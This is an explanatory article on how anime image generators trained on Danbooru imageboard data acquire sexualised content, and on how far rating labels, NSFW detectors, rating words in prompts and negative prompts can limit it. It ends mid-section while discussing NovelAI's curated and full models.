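# Sexualised Content in Anime Image Generators Trained on Imageboard Data, and the Limits of Dataset Filtering

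## Imageboards, tags and how image generators learn from them

Anime image generators are programs that turn a written prompt into a picture in the style of Japanese animation and comics. Many of them learned that style from imageboards, which are websites where users post pictures, and especially from Danbooru. Danbooru hosts sexual drawings alongside ordinary ones, so people who train generators on it usually filter the dataset by removing unwanted pictures before the model learns from them. The success of filtering depends on how well the board's labels describe its pictures and on what people do to the model after its first training.

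### The board and its tags

A programmer known as Albert launched Danbooru in May 2005. In March 2007 its administrator took the site down for some months and released the database and source code. Other developers used the code to start their own boards, known as "boorus". Danbooru came back later that year, and by December 2025 it held more than 10 million pictures. Users repost many of them from artists' pages on Twitter and on Pixiv, a Japanese art site. The operators allow sexual drawings and rely on tags and a rating, a single label for how explicit a picture is, so that readers can filter what they see. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), a paper on what fine-tuning does to a model's safety training, describes explicit material as a significant but not dominant part of the board.

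The tags are what drew machine-learning researchers. A tag is a short label that any user can add, and Danbooru sorts its tags into five groups:

- the artist;
- the "copyright", meaning the series, film or game that the drawing borrows from;
- the character;
- general description, which covers hair, clothing, posture, expression and much else;
- metadata about the file itself, such as its resolution.

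*Danbooru2021* (Branwen and the Danbooru community, 2022), the documentation for a widely used copy of the board, compares Danbooru's tagging with the standard research collections of the time. ImageNet sorts a million photographs into 1,000 categories. MS COCO has 328,000 pictures with one-sentence descriptions, and the documentation estimates that about five tags could replace most of them. A Danbooru picture has more than thirty tags on average. A model trained on such tags can learn what a sleeve or a raised hand looks like, whereas a one-word category would teach it only "person".

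Branwen judged that almost every tag on a picture is correct, but that a missing tag means little because no user knows the whole vocabulary. After looking over some rarer tags by eye, he guessed that they appear on fewer than 10% of the pictures they fit. Even a much smaller shortfall would matter for filtering, because removing pictures by tag removes only those that a user has labelled.

*Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024), a report on the anime generator of that name, found noticeably more female characters than male ones on Danbooru. It also found tags with two meanings. "Doctor", for example, is both a profession and the name of a character, and an early version of the model confused them.

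### Snapshots, copies and the NovelAI affair

Researchers were training on imageboard pictures well before modern generators existed, with mixed results. In *Towards the Automatic Anime Characters Creation with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2017) wrote that earlier programs produced blurred faces because imageboard pictures varied too much in style and quality. They collected character portraits from a game retailer's site instead. Imageboard users tag pictures by hand, but these portraits had no tags, so the researchers had to estimate the tags with a separate program.

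Branwen made the board much easier to use by publishing, with the operators' permission, yearly fixed copies of its pictures and tags. The first, Danbooru2017, held 2.94 million pictures and 77.5 million tags. The last, Danbooru2021, covers the site from its launch to the end of 2021 and holds 4.9 million pictures and 162 million tags. As of 2025 Branwen was unsure whether to resume the series because the legal climate had changed, image generators needed far more data than Danbooru could supply, good anime generators already existed, and users wanted updates more than once a year. Danbooru2021 is offline because several people reported inconsistent files and metadata.

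Others continued to copy Danbooru. *TIPO* (2024), a paper on expanding short prompts into detailed ones, used a community copy called Danbooru2023 that reaches picture number 7,349,999. *AnimeAdapter* (Han, 2026) started from Danbooru2025, whose metadata lists about 9.1 million entries, and kept about 4.5 million after selecting for safe-for-work pictures of a single character. Because it applied both conditions together, the drop does not show how much of the board is sexual. *Asuka-FM* (November 2026), a paper on training image models with consumer hardware, still cites Danbooru2023.

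Most artists whose work was on the board had little reason to know about any of this until October 2022. On 3 October, NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, added an anime image generator. Its output was good enough to alarm illustrators in Japan, and users began asking where the training pictures came from. Replying to one of them from its official Twitter account, NovelAI said it had trained the model on Danbooru. By 5 October, Danbooru's operators had published a statement in Japanese saying that they had no affiliation with NovelAI and neither endorsed nor condoned its use of artists' work for machine learning.

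That reply is somewhat at odds with the permission they had given for the research snapshots, though one can object to a paid generator without regretting a free research archive. Nobody asked the artists in either case, and the law gave them little recourse. Lawyers interviewed for Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan’s anime community* (2022) pointed to a 2018 amendment that lets developers in Japan train on copyrighted pictures without permission, and one of them thought successful suits against AI firms unlikely.

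NovelAI's later account of its data is vaguer than its tweet. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes about 6 million images from "crowd-sourced platforms", and its dataset section names no site. Branwen says that the company never used his snapshots and apparently kept its own live mirror of the board. If so, suspending the snapshots does little to stop a company that can copy the site directly.

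### How a diffusion model learns from tagged pictures

NovelAI's generator and nearly all of its rivals are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and a text-to-image model learns to do so with the help of a caption. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the procedure, which for a board picture goes like this:

1. The developer takes a picture and its caption. The caption is often just the picture's tags in a row.
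2. A text encoder turns the caption into lists of numbers, *c*.
3. The training program adds random noise, *ε*, to the picture. The amount depends on a step number, *t*: at low steps the drawing is still plain to see, and at high ones it has all but vanished.
4. The network receives the noisy picture *x_t*, the step number and the encoded caption, and predicts which noise the program added. Call its prediction *ε_θ(x_t, t, c)*.
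5. The program computes the squared error, ‖*ε* − *ε_θ(x_t, t, c)*‖², and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make it smaller.

After many millions of such steps, the network can start from pure noise and remove it gradually, using the user's prompt at each stage, until a new picture remains. The starting noise is random, so one prompt produces many different pictures. A prompt that gives ten harmless pictures may still give a sexual one on the eleventh try, so a model's tendency to produce sexual images is expressed as a rate.

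The text encoder is usually ready-made, commonly CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions to give a picture and a matching text similar numbers. The image network uses the encoder's output through a mechanism called cross-attention. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains that this makes the result depend on both the words of the prompt and their context. A tag's effect therefore depends on what accompanied it in training, and the tag doesn't correspond to one fixed picture.

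The error in step 5 covers the whole picture, including things the caption does not mention. If many pictures tagged with an ordinary garment also show a sexualised posture that nobody tagged, the network can lower its error by drawing that posture whenever a caption names the garment. Park and colleagues met a version of this problem when they dropped random tags from captions during training, a common way to keep a model from depending on seeing all of them. The model occasionally produced provocative pictures. The team then kept the tags for provocative content in every caption where they belonged, so that the model would associate such content with those words and users could avoid it by leaving them out.

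Newer projects often replace rows of tags with prose, but the prose keeps the board's vocabulary. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reproduces its team's instructions to a captioning model for anime pictures, which were to treat the board's tags as anchors and weave them into natural sentences.

Few anime developers train a model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing checkpoint, a complete and usable set of model weights, by continuing to train it on their own pictures. All the anime models that Park and colleagues compared began as Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a general-purpose model from Stability AI. The fine-tuning sets ranged from 2.1 million pictures for Animagine XL 3.1 to 20 million for the latest Illustrious, which adds synthetic images. Ossa and colleagues spent about 75,000 hours of processor time on fine-tuning, using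 high-end Nvidia chips, and report a larger computing budget than the original SDXL run. After that much further training, the content of the new pictures may matter more than what Stability AI filtered out of its own data.

An adapter changes a model with far less training. The most common type, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), leaves the checkpoint's weights as they are and learns a small correction to add to them. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights contains a million numbers, but a LoRA might store its correction as two smaller tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which multiply to give a full-size table but contain only 16,000 numbers. Because there is so little to learn, a few dozen pictures can be enough. *Interactive Drawing Guidance for Anime Illustrations with Diffusion Model* (2025) used 40 to give Stable Diffusion an anime style.

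Adapters now far outnumber complete models. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters among everything users had published up to January 2025 on CivitAI, the most active site for sharing image models. A developer who filters a checkpoint's training data does not control what data others use to train those adapters.

### Three kinds of sexual content

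Sexual content falls into three categories, which filters catch with very different success. Explicit content shows a sexual act or genitals. Nudity is an unclothed or partly unclothed body without either of those. An implicit sexual pose has no nudity or sexual act, but the posture, framing or expression sexualises the clothed figure. Two viewers can disagree about whether a drawing belongs in this last category, but they seldom disagree about whether it shows a sexual act. *Safety Alignment Backfires* used only Danbooru pictures without direct nudity, yet it mentions "subtle sexual nuances" in some of them, as an impression and without a count.

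Explicit content and nudity are the most obvious failures when a user has asked for nothing sexual. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded checkpoints on CivitAI a one-word prompt, either "woman" or "man", with the same settings and starting noise. The women came out mostly nude and the men often in professional dress. This test used too few pictures to measure how often this happens, and not all ten were anime models, but the prompts were neutral. A sexualised pose without nudity is less shocking but harder to filter out, because a detector that looks for bare skin will not flag it.

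Adapters make it easy to imitate real people, who, unlike drawn characters, can be harmed. CivitAI labelled 33,804 adapters, about 15% of the total, as imitations of identifiable individuals. The site has since banned such content, but the ban does not remove copies that people had already downloaded. With one of these adapters, a user can combine a real person's face with any body or pose the checkpoint has learned. Explicit and nude fakes cause the most serious harm, and Wagner and Cetinic cite cases that ended in suicide or killing. A fake that shows someone clothed but in a sexual pose can also humiliate them, and a rule against nudity or explicit content would not cover it.

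Child protection concerns make all three kinds more serious. Many anime characters look young, and nobody can reliably determine a character's age from a drawing. Wagner and Cetinic examined the training captions they could extract from CivitAI's most downloaded models. About 5.6% of the models with extractable captions had some that included words usually referring to sexualised depictions of minors. This shows that the labels were used in training, but not what the models draw. Explicit or nude pictures of childlike characters contain something an ordinary detector can recognise. To identify a clothed child in a sexualised pose, a program would have to judge both the apparent age and the meaning of the pose, which a nudity detector does not do.

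## How pictures are rated and filtered before training

Anyone who posts a picture on Danbooru must choose one rating for it. The rating may be wrong, but unlike a tag it is never missing, so it is the obvious label to filter by. Developers who want more certainty can add a detector, a program that analyses the picture itself for sexual or otherwise unsafe content.

### Three ratings, then four

For most of its history, Danbooru had three ratings. *Danbooru2021* describes "safe" as covering fairly ordinary pictures, including characters in swimsuits, "questionable" as covering nudity, very revealing swimsuits and highly suggestive situations, and "explicit" as covering anything pornographic. A clothed character in a suggestive pose could therefore be rated safe or questionable, depending on how suggestive the uploader found the pose.

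Branwen put the shares at 77% safe, 15% questionable and 10% explicit. These add up to 102%, slightly more than rounding to whole numbers can explain, so at least one is a little off. In a collection of 4.9 million pictures, they come to roughly 3.8 million safe, 700,000 questionable and 500,000 explicit.

He also noticed that uploaders seemed to choose "questionable" when they could not decide between "safe" and "explicit", so the true number of safe pictures may be higher. This helps a developer who keeps only safe pictures, because most doubtful cases are left out of the dataset. A developer who removes only explicit pictures keeps those cases, and some of them will be explicit.

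The board now has four ratings: general, sensitive, questionable and explicit. The first two roughly divide the old "safe" group. Under Danbooru's rating guide, general pictures contain nothing sexualised, while sensitive broadly covers swimwear, underwear and mildly suggestive poses. Nudity without visible genitals is usually rated questionable, and sexual acts or visible genitals are rated explicit. Ratings can also reflect violence or drug use, so a picture with a stronger rating isn't always sexual.

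Old filtering code can select the wrong pictures under the new rating scheme. In the Danbooru2021 files, "s" stands for safe. In the board's current search system, "s" stands for sensitive and "g" for general, according to the documentation of animedex, a Python tool for querying anime sites. An old script that keeps only "s" will therefore discard every general picture in new data and keep the mildly suggestive ones. The developer might not notice, because the script would produce no error message and the result would contain little nudity.

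Other boards define the same ratings differently. The Wandering Inn Wiki's *Booru:Tagging Guideline*, written for a web serial's fan board, rates visible female nipples and very gory pictures as explicit. It rates displayed underwear and sexual posing as "questionable", which is stricter than Danbooru's treatment of the milder cases. A developer who pools pictures from several boards and filters them by rating name therefore applies several standards at once.

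Branwen had listed a rating classifier among the models he thought would be useful, and DeepGHS, a group that publishes tools for anime pictures, trained several on Danbooru's four-way scheme. Their accuracy gives some indirect evidence of how predictable the board's ratings are. The best of three matched the board's rating 84% of the time, and the smallest 75%. With four groups of similar size, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Some of the mismatches are the classifiers' mistakes and some are probably inconsistent ratings, but an accuracy figure can't separate the two. It also counts every mismatch equally, although mistaking a general picture for a sensitive one doesn't affect a filter that keeps both.

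Tags are not much help with borderline cases. *Danbooru*, an article on the fan-community wiki Fanlore, notes that the board does not tag subjective qualities such as "sexy". Only the rating records the overall judgement that a picture is sexualised.

Users can correct the board's labels after a picture goes up, but a downloaded copy keeps the labels from the day of the download, so later corrections appear only in newer copies. Branwen published each year's copy in the following January or February, partly to give users time to correct the labels on recent pictures.

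### Reader filters and their use in training

Danbooru users can turn on safe mode in their account settings to hide pictures outside the milder ratings. They can also keep a personal blacklist of tags, which hides every picture with one of those tags but misses pictures that nobody has given the relevant tag.

Danbooru's founder created Safebooru in 2009 as a separate view of the site that showed only safe pictures, for people who wanted no sexual ones. According to Fanlore, the operators later closed it because it burdened the servers for little benefit, an unaffiliated site took the name, and a newer official mirror now leaves out explicit art. TV Tropes, a wiki about popular media, describes the official Safebooru as still open and limited to pictures rated general that lack certain blacklisted tags. A dataset with "Safebooru" in its name could therefore come from either of two sites,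 and from before or after the ratings changed.

Model trainers began using these filters early. In 2017 Jin and colleagues named Danbooru and Safebooru as sources with enough pictures to train an image generator. Branwen offered the safe subset as a separate download, with every picture reduced to 512 by 512 pixels. The 2018 version had 2,232,462 pictures and took up 241 gigabytes, while the full collection of 3.33 million took up 2.5 terabytes. Anyone short of disk space had a good reason to choose the safe subset, whatever they thought about sexual content.

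But ratings that work well for readers can be too unreliable for training. A reader sees perhaps a few hundred pictures in an evening and can close any that are misrated. A developer collects every picture on the site, so errors that readers rarely see can add tens of thousands of misrated pictures to the dataset. Deleting those pictures from the dataset after training does not change the model.

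The effects of hiding too much also differ. A reader who finds safe mode too strict can turn it off, but a model never learns from the pictures its developer removed.

### Where to make the cut

A developer who filters by rating has three realistic choices. The shares below are based on Branwen's figures for the old ratings, assuming that the general and sensitive ratings together roughly match the old safe rating.

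| Ratings kept | Approximate share of the board | Sexual content that remains if every rating is correct |
|---|---|---|
| General only | Some part of the 77% | Very little, apart from poses that the uploader thought innocent |
| General and sensitive | 77% | Revealing clothing, underwear and mildly suggestive posture |
| Everything except explicit | 90% | All of the above, plus nudity and highly suggestive situations |

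Keeping only pictures rated "general" is the safest choice, but it removes a lot of harmless material. A drawing of a family at the beach may be rated "sensitive" because of the swimwear, and a model trained on few such drawings will probably produce bad ones.

Keeping only general and sensitive pictures is a common compromise. The *Anime Danbooru Rating Dataset* (DeepGHS, 2023) treats those two ratings as safe for work and the other two as unsafe. It has about 1.28 million pictures, with between 278,000 and 342,000 in each rating. This even spread helps when training a classifier, but the counts don't show how common each rating is on the board.

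The *Danbooru2024 Dataset* appears to make the same cut. It keeps about 6.5 million of an initial 8.3 million entries, after removing those with unsafe ratings and those covered by opt-outs. The 78% that remains is very close to the old safe share, so the dataset probably still includes the sensitive pictures. It is presented as more "audience-friendly", but its page still carries the label "not-for-all-audiences".

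Removing only explicit pictures keeps the most data. Compared with the middle option, it adds roughly 700,000 pictures from the group that includes nudity. A model trained on them can easily learn what an unclothed body looks like, even though few of its training pictures show sexual acts.

None of these cuts separates posture from clothing. The sensitive rating covers both an ordinary swimming scene and a clothed character in a deliberately sexual pose, so a developer has to keep or remove both. Artists also often publish safe and explicit versions of the same drawing, which Danbooru stores as related pictures. If only the clothing differs, the filter removes the nude version but keeps the clothed one, and the model can still learn the pose from it.

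### How detectors score a picture

A detector usually gives each picture a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Detectors differ greatly in what their scores measure, and this largely determines which pictures get through.

NudeNet, a common detector, looks for exposed body parts. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering what image generators produce, used nine of its categories, including feet, armpits and the belly as well as breasts and genitals, with a threshold of 0.6. Under this rule, a barefoot character counts as inappropriate. NudeNet has nothing to flag in a picture of a fully clothed character in a sexual pose. *SHIFT* also used Q16, a detector that judges the picture as a whole, and counted an image as inappropriate if either program flagged it.

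Other detectors assign the whole picture to a category or compare it with a list of ideas. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, examined three that researchers had used on datasets or generated images ("NSFW" means "not safe for work"):

- **NSFW-CNN** gives separate scores for neutral pictures, ordinary drawings, suggestive pictures, pornography and drawn pornography. The audit counted a picture as unsafe if its pornography score was above 0.7.
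- **CLIP-classifier** takes the numbers that CLIP produces for a picture and feeds them to a small network trained on about 242,000 examples. The network gives a single score, again with a threshold of 0.7.
- **CLIP-distance** compares CLIP's numbers for the picture with its numbers for 17 written concepts, which its makers have not disclosed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 includes it as a safety checker and shows a black image in place of any picture it flags.

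The rule for NSFW-CNN can let sexual anime drawings through. Drawn pornography has its own category, so the program can classify a sexual drawing correctly, give it a low score for ordinary pornography, and let it pass. Suggestive pictures can pass in the same way. Anyone who reuses this detector on imageboard pictures should check which of the five scores the filter uses.

A newer approach is to ask an image question-answering model whether a picture shows certain content. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a detector of this kind, which uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score, with a threshold of 0.5. A developer could ask about posture in the same way without further training, although the answer depends on how well the model interprets the question and the drawing.

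*Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a closely related study, compared this kind of detector with three others, using human labels as the standard. The researchers chose the question-based one for its accuracy and flexibility. They traced some of the remaining disagreement to differences in how much sexual content a picture can contain before people or detectors label it unsafe.

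That disagreement is hard to avoid because there is no natural threshold. *MONET* (2026), a large open collection of pictures and captions, filtered its data with three detectors. Two gave continuous scores, and the pictures changed gradually from clearly safe to explicit as the scores rose. The third gave just a yes or no, and many of the pictures it rejected were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe.

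Some detectors have a separate category for suggestive pictures. *SafeVision* (2025), a system for checking images against a written policy, has one for highly sexual pictures without exposed genitals or explicit acts. It includes clothed people who appear to be having sex, close attention to certain parts of the body, and cartoons that suggest sex. This category describes implicit sexual poses much better than a list of exposed body parts does, but a good definition does not guarantee that the detector can recognise such a pose in a drawing.

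### Photographs and drawings

Most image classifiers are trained on photographs, and *Danbooru2021* gives several reasons why they may fail on anime. Photographs are full of texture, and many neural networks rely on it heavily. They may recognise a leopard by its spots and make little use of its shape. An anime drawing consists mostly of lines and flat colour, and may have no colour at all, so these networks may miss a leopard that a person would recognise from a few black lines. Artists also exaggerate proportions and tilt the viewpoint.

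Branwen pointed out that ordinary face detectors had trouble with anime faces, so programmers had to build special ones. He suspected that nudity detectors would have similar trouble, but he was reasoning from a related task and gave no error rate for nudity. The comparison also doesn't show which kind of error to expect. A detector could miss drawn nudity because the skin has no texture, or flag harmless drawings because large areas of flat, pale colour resemble skin.

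Companies that sell or run moderation systems treat drawings as a separate problem. According to the documentation for Hive's *Visual Moderation*, a commercial detector, some of its categories treat drawings the same way as photographs and others do not. A customer who picks the wrong category could filter photographs well but remove almost no drawings. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the social network Bluesky has a separate label for figurative sexual content, which mainly covers anime, animal-like and computer-rendered characters with exaggerated sexual features.

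For anime, developers can instead train a classifier on the board's own pictures, as DeepGHS did. Auto-taggers, which predict board-style tags, can learn ratings at the same time, and AnimeTimm's main public dataset has a rating for each of its 5.9 million pictures. Training on drawings avoids the mismatch with photographs, but the classifier then learns from the same ratings that the developer wanted to check. If uploaders regularly give a certain kind of sexual pose a mild rating, the classifier will tend to do the same.

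### False alarms and gender

Leu and colleagues tested how often their three detectors wrongly flagged safe-for-work pictures. They used 11,106 web pictures of people from Google Conceptual Captions and 11,628 everyday scenes with people from MS COCO. For comparison, they added 11,685 pictures without people.

The detectors made few mistakes on the pictures without people. CLIP-classifier flagged one, NSFW-CNN flagged 10 and CLIP-distance flagged 131. But CLIP-classifier flagged 834 of the web pictures, or 7.5%, which suggests that it had learned to associate the presence of a person with unsafe content.

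On the web pictures, one of the three detectors flagged 18.5% of those showing women as unsafe, compared with 0.7% of those showing men. The other two detectors also flagged women more often, but the gaps were far smaller, and CLIP-distance showed almost no gap on MS COCO (1.25% against 1.24%). Most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sport, eating or posing for a camera.

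Leu and colleagues then mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the result. For CLIP-classifier it was usually the face, especially a woman's face. In one picture, the woman's face influenced the result more than the body of the man beside her, who was showing much more skin. Hands and people eating also caused false alarms, and CLIP-distance flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

All three detectors flagged pictures of lighter-skinned people more often than pictures of darker-skinned people, though the test had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. In most comparisons, they also flagged younger people more often than older people. CLIP-distance wrongly flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children, many of them babies in nappies or without clothes.

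The audit did not measure how many unsafe pictures the detectors missed, because the researchers had no reliable set of unsafe pictures to test with, and collecting one raises ethical problems. They also did not test anime, so the 18.5% figure may not hold for Danbooru. The result is still a concern because most characters on Danbooru are female. If a detector has a similar bias on drawings, it will remove many ordinary pictures of women, and the sexual ones it misses will make up a larger share of the training pictures of women.

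*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared detectors with human judgement on 400 generated images. Two people independently marked each image as safe or unsafe, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion safety checker, the same type of detector as CLIP-distance, matched their final labels on 59.0% of the images. The detectors Unsafe Diffusion and Moderation API matched them on 73.5% and 89.2%, respectively. The unsafe categories included violence, hate and politics as well as sex, so these figures do not show how well each detector recognises nudity. They also combine missed unsafe images with false alarms, which a developer filtering a dataset would want to know separately.

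In the same study, one detector was used to block unsafe images and Moderation API to check those that got through. For Bagel, an image generator from ByteDance, filtering cut the average unsafe score on one set of deliberately unsafe prompts from 0.473 to 0.267, still more than half the original score.

Human labels can be wrong too. *VModA* (2025), a paper on image moderation, gives examples from a pornography dataset. Some pictures labelled neutral used everyday objects to represent sexual organs, and some labelled pornographic showed nothing explicit when viewed on their own. A test that treats such labels as correct will count some of the detector's correct answers as mistakes.

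### A worked example

An example with invented error rates shows how rating errors and detector errors combine. Suppose a developer starts with 3.8 million pictures rated safe, 1% of which are actually unsafe. The developer runs a detector that catches 90% of the unsafe pictures (90% recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones.

| | Unsafe pictures | Acceptable pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
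| Before the detector | 38,000 | 3,762,000 | 3,800,000 |
| Removed | 34,200 | 75,240 | 109,440 |
| Left for training | 3,800 | 3,686,760 | 3,690,560 |

With *N* pictures, an unsafe share *p*, recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the detector misses *Np*(1 − *r*) unsafe pictures and discards *N*(1 − *p*)*f* acceptable ones. In this example, filtering lowers the unsafe share from 1% to about 0.1%. More than two-thirds of the discarded pictures are acceptable, because acceptable pictures far outnumbered unsafe ones before filtering.

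Losing 75,000 of 3.8 million pictures is probably acceptable, but stricter filtering can make a model's output worse. In *Rethinking The Danbooru 2021 Dataset*, a developer known as lxj616 describes filtering the safe subset for clear, usable poses rather than for sexual content. Filtering by CLIP score reduced more than 3 million pictures to 600,000, and a program that locates joints reduced those to 363,000. Of 20 pictures sampled at random from the remainder, eight were suitable, six were doubtful and six were unusable. A further cut to 101,000 made the generated images worse, because the model had too few examples of many poses.

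The 90% recall is the most optimistic assumption in the example. A detector may reach it on obvious pornography, but a person has already rated the unsafe pictures in a safe subset as mild. Many of them will be borderline, and those are likely to be difficult for a detector too. If recall on these pictures were 50%, the detector would miss 19,000 of them, five times as many as at 90%.

The example also covers only pictures with the wrong rating. If another 5% of the safe subset showed clothed characters in sexualised poses, all correctly rated as sensitive, that would be 190,000 pictures, fifty times the 3,800 that the detector missed. A detector for exposed genitals or breasts would leave nearly all of them in the training data, and they would not count as errors in either its recall or the accuracy of the ratings.

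## How tags and ratings become controls in the model

Developers who filter by rating need the label only for that step, but many developers of anime models also write it into each picture's training caption, next to the tags. The model learns the rating like any other word in the caption, so a user can type it to request a mild or sexual picture.

### From a board picture to a prompt

CircleStone Labs' *Anima*, the model card of an anime generator released in 2026, includes a harmless example whose tags describe a smiling girl in a Santa costume, holding a gift box in front of a white background. The tags also name the character, the series and the artist. For a picture like this, the board also stores a rating, an upload date and a score from users' votes, separately from the tags.

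The developer combines all of this into one line of text. Anima's line starts with words for quality, year and safety, such as "normal quality", "year 2025" and "safe". The number of characters comes next, followed by the character, series and artist, and then the remaining tags in any order. Illustrious puts the rating after the character's name, and the quality and year at the end. Park and colleagues borrowed the idea of a fixed order from NovelAI and think it helps teach the model to follow instructions.

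A user who wants a similar picture types a line in the same format. They would probably change "normal quality" to "best quality", and they might swap the gift box for a snowman. If they leave in "twitter username", a tag for pictures that show an account name, the model may draw something like one in the corner. They can keep "safe", which CircleStone Labs includes in the opening words it recommends for prompts.

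Training does not always use the full caption. For later versions of Illustrious, the training program shortens captions 64% of the time, to as few as four tags, so that the model also learns to handle short prompts. The program never drops the tags for provocative content. Anima's training also dropped tags at random, but CircleStone Labs does not say whether the safety words were exempt.

A caption also has to match the part of the picture used in training. Ossa and colleagues give the example of a picture of a king, where cropping to a square removes his crown but the caption still mentions it. They avoided most cropping by grouping pictures of similar shape. Cropping causes the same problem with ratings. If it removes whatever made a picture explicit, the model learns to connect the word "explicit" with what is left, which may be an ordinary face.

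### Quality words

Illustrious bases its quality tags on the scores that pictures received on the board. Roughly the lowest-scoring 8% are tagged "worst quality" and the top 8% "masterpiece", with four grades in between. Anima has a similar set, plus nine numbered grades from a program that estimates how attractive a picture is.

Developers recommend these words for most prompts. NovelAI's *Add Quality Tags Toggle* says the service adds them automatically as hidden text unless the user turns the feature off. It also warns that the words may make the generator more likely to draw anime characters, so they evidently affect more than quality.

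Quality tags based on votes could also affect sexual content. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pictures are mild, 100 are questionable or explicit, and voters prefer the sexual ones. If the top 8%, tagged "masterpiece", consists of 54 mild pictures and 26 sexual ones, about 33% of the "masterpieces" are sexual, compared with 10% of all the pictures. Someone who typed "masterpiece" just to get a well-drawn picture would more than triple the chance of getting a sexual one.

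Park and colleagues found that scores varied between ratings and over time. They corrected for this by calculating grades from percentiles within a moving window, but they don't report which ratings scored higher or how well the correction worked. Taking the top 8% of each rating separately would solve the problem in the example, because it would select 72 mild pictures and 8 sexual ones, so sexual pictures would again make up 10% of the total.

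### Prompts without a rating word

The rating word is easy to forget. Cagliostro Research Lab's *Animagine XL 4.0 Zero*, the model card of another anime generator, has a place for one in its prompt template but leaves it out of its sample code. CircleStone Labs also leaves it out of its example prompts written in sentences.

What the model draws then depends on the ratings of the training pictures that had the same tags. If *x* is the picture, *c* the prompt and *r* the rating,

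*p*(*x*|*c*) = Σ_*r* *p*(*r*|*c*) *p*(*x*|*c*, *r*)

Here *p*(*r*|*c*) is the share of pictures with those tags that have rating *r*, and *p*(*x*|*c*, *r*) is the probability of drawing *x* given both the tags and the rating. The sum runs over all the ratings, so a prompt without a rating word produces pictures of each rating in proportion to how often that rating appeared with the prompt's tags.

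In an invented example, 60% of the pictures with certain tags are general, 30% sensitive, 8% questionable and 2% explicit. The table shows what a model would generate if it had learned these shares perfectly.

| Rating | All pictures kept, no rating word | Questionable and explicit deleted, no rating word | All pictures kept, "general" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 60% | 67% | 100% |
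| Sensitive | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| Questionable | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Deletion removes the nudity and sexual acts if the ratings are correct. But it raises the suggestive share from 30% to 33%, because the same number of sensitive pictures is now part of a smaller total. In theory, the rating word removes that share as well.

When the training set keeps all the pictures and the prompt has no rating word, one generated image in ten is questionable or explicit. A user who generates four images at a time has a 34% chance of getting at least one such image per batch (1 − 0.9⁴).

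More detailed prompts can change these shares. A gift box and winter clothes probably appear mostly in mild pictures, so adding them makes a mild result more likely. A prompt that asks only for one girl rules out very little, so the result will be closer to the mix on the whole board, where about a quarter of pictures are questionable or explicit, judging by *Danbooru2021*.

This fits CircleStone Labs' warning that Anima may generate "undesired content", especially from short prompts. The lab advises writing more detailed prompts and using the safety words. Diffusion Doodles' *Anima*, a newsletter review, gives the same warning and adds that it matters most for people who reuse old tag prompts with little detail. Neither source reports how often undesired content appears.

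A small test of quality words points to the same mechanism. In iPentec's *Animaの画像生成結果、SDXL(Illustrious)との比較* (2026), a Japanese comparison of Anima with Illustrious, a designer generated pictures of a girl in a white dress and silver gauntlets, with and without Anima's numbered quality words. The pictures looked more like television anime without these words and had the smoother shading of an illustration with them. The designer guessed that the illustrations had numbered grades in training and the anime frames did not, so leaving out the numbers favoured the frames. The difference was an impression from four images per setting, but it is what the formula would predict.

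The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes some training captions had no rating word. If every caption had one, the model never learned what to draw without one, and the result is hard to predict. The training method can also change the shares. For NovelAI's third model, Ossa and colleagues gave less weight to pictures with very common tags and more to pictures with rare ones, and used more selective data in the later stages of training.

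Illustrious keeps provocative tags in the caption of every image that has them, so a prompt without these tags draws only on images that nobody tagged as provocative, which are mostly mild.

### Negative prompts

Users can also list things they don't want in a separate negative prompt. At each step, the network makes one prediction of the noise for the ordinary prompt, *c*, and another for the negative prompt, *n*. The program combines them:

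*ε̂* = *ε_θ*(*x_t*, *t*, *n*) + *w* [*ε_θ*(*x_t*, *t*, *c*) − *ε_θ*(*x_t*, *t*, *n*)]

*w* is the guidance scale, and values above 1 push the picture towards the ordinary prompt and away from the negative one. This only works for things the model has learned to recognise. Park and colleagues found it effective against the provocative tags they had kept in their captions. They also released "guided" versions of Illustrious, which add a control on provocative content based on a method for training small adapters.

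Negative prompts don't work on every version of a model. ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0* (2026) reported the July 2026 release of Turbo, a faster version of Anima. CircleStone Labs recommends that new users start with Turbo and set the guidance scale to 1. At that value the two negative terms in the formula cancel out, so the negative prompt has no effect. The lab also advises putting safety words in both prompts, but with Turbo at this setting, only those in the ordinary prompt can have an effect.

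### What developers say they removed

Some developers use ratings to remove sexual pictures. Han removed everything rated questionable or explicit from AnimeAdapter's training data and described this as common practice in the community. The developers of the better-known generators are less clear about what they removed. Waifu Diffusion, an early one, was made by training Stable Diffusion further on 56,000 Danbooru pictures. Its model card, *waifu-diffusion*, describes a random sample filtered by a program that scores how attractive a picture is. This doesn't replace a rating filter, because a well-drawn explicit picture can get a high score.

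NovelAI offers the clearest pairs of filtered and less filtered models. Its *Image Generation Models* lists a "Curated" and a "Full" model for each of versions 1, 4, 4.5 and 5.

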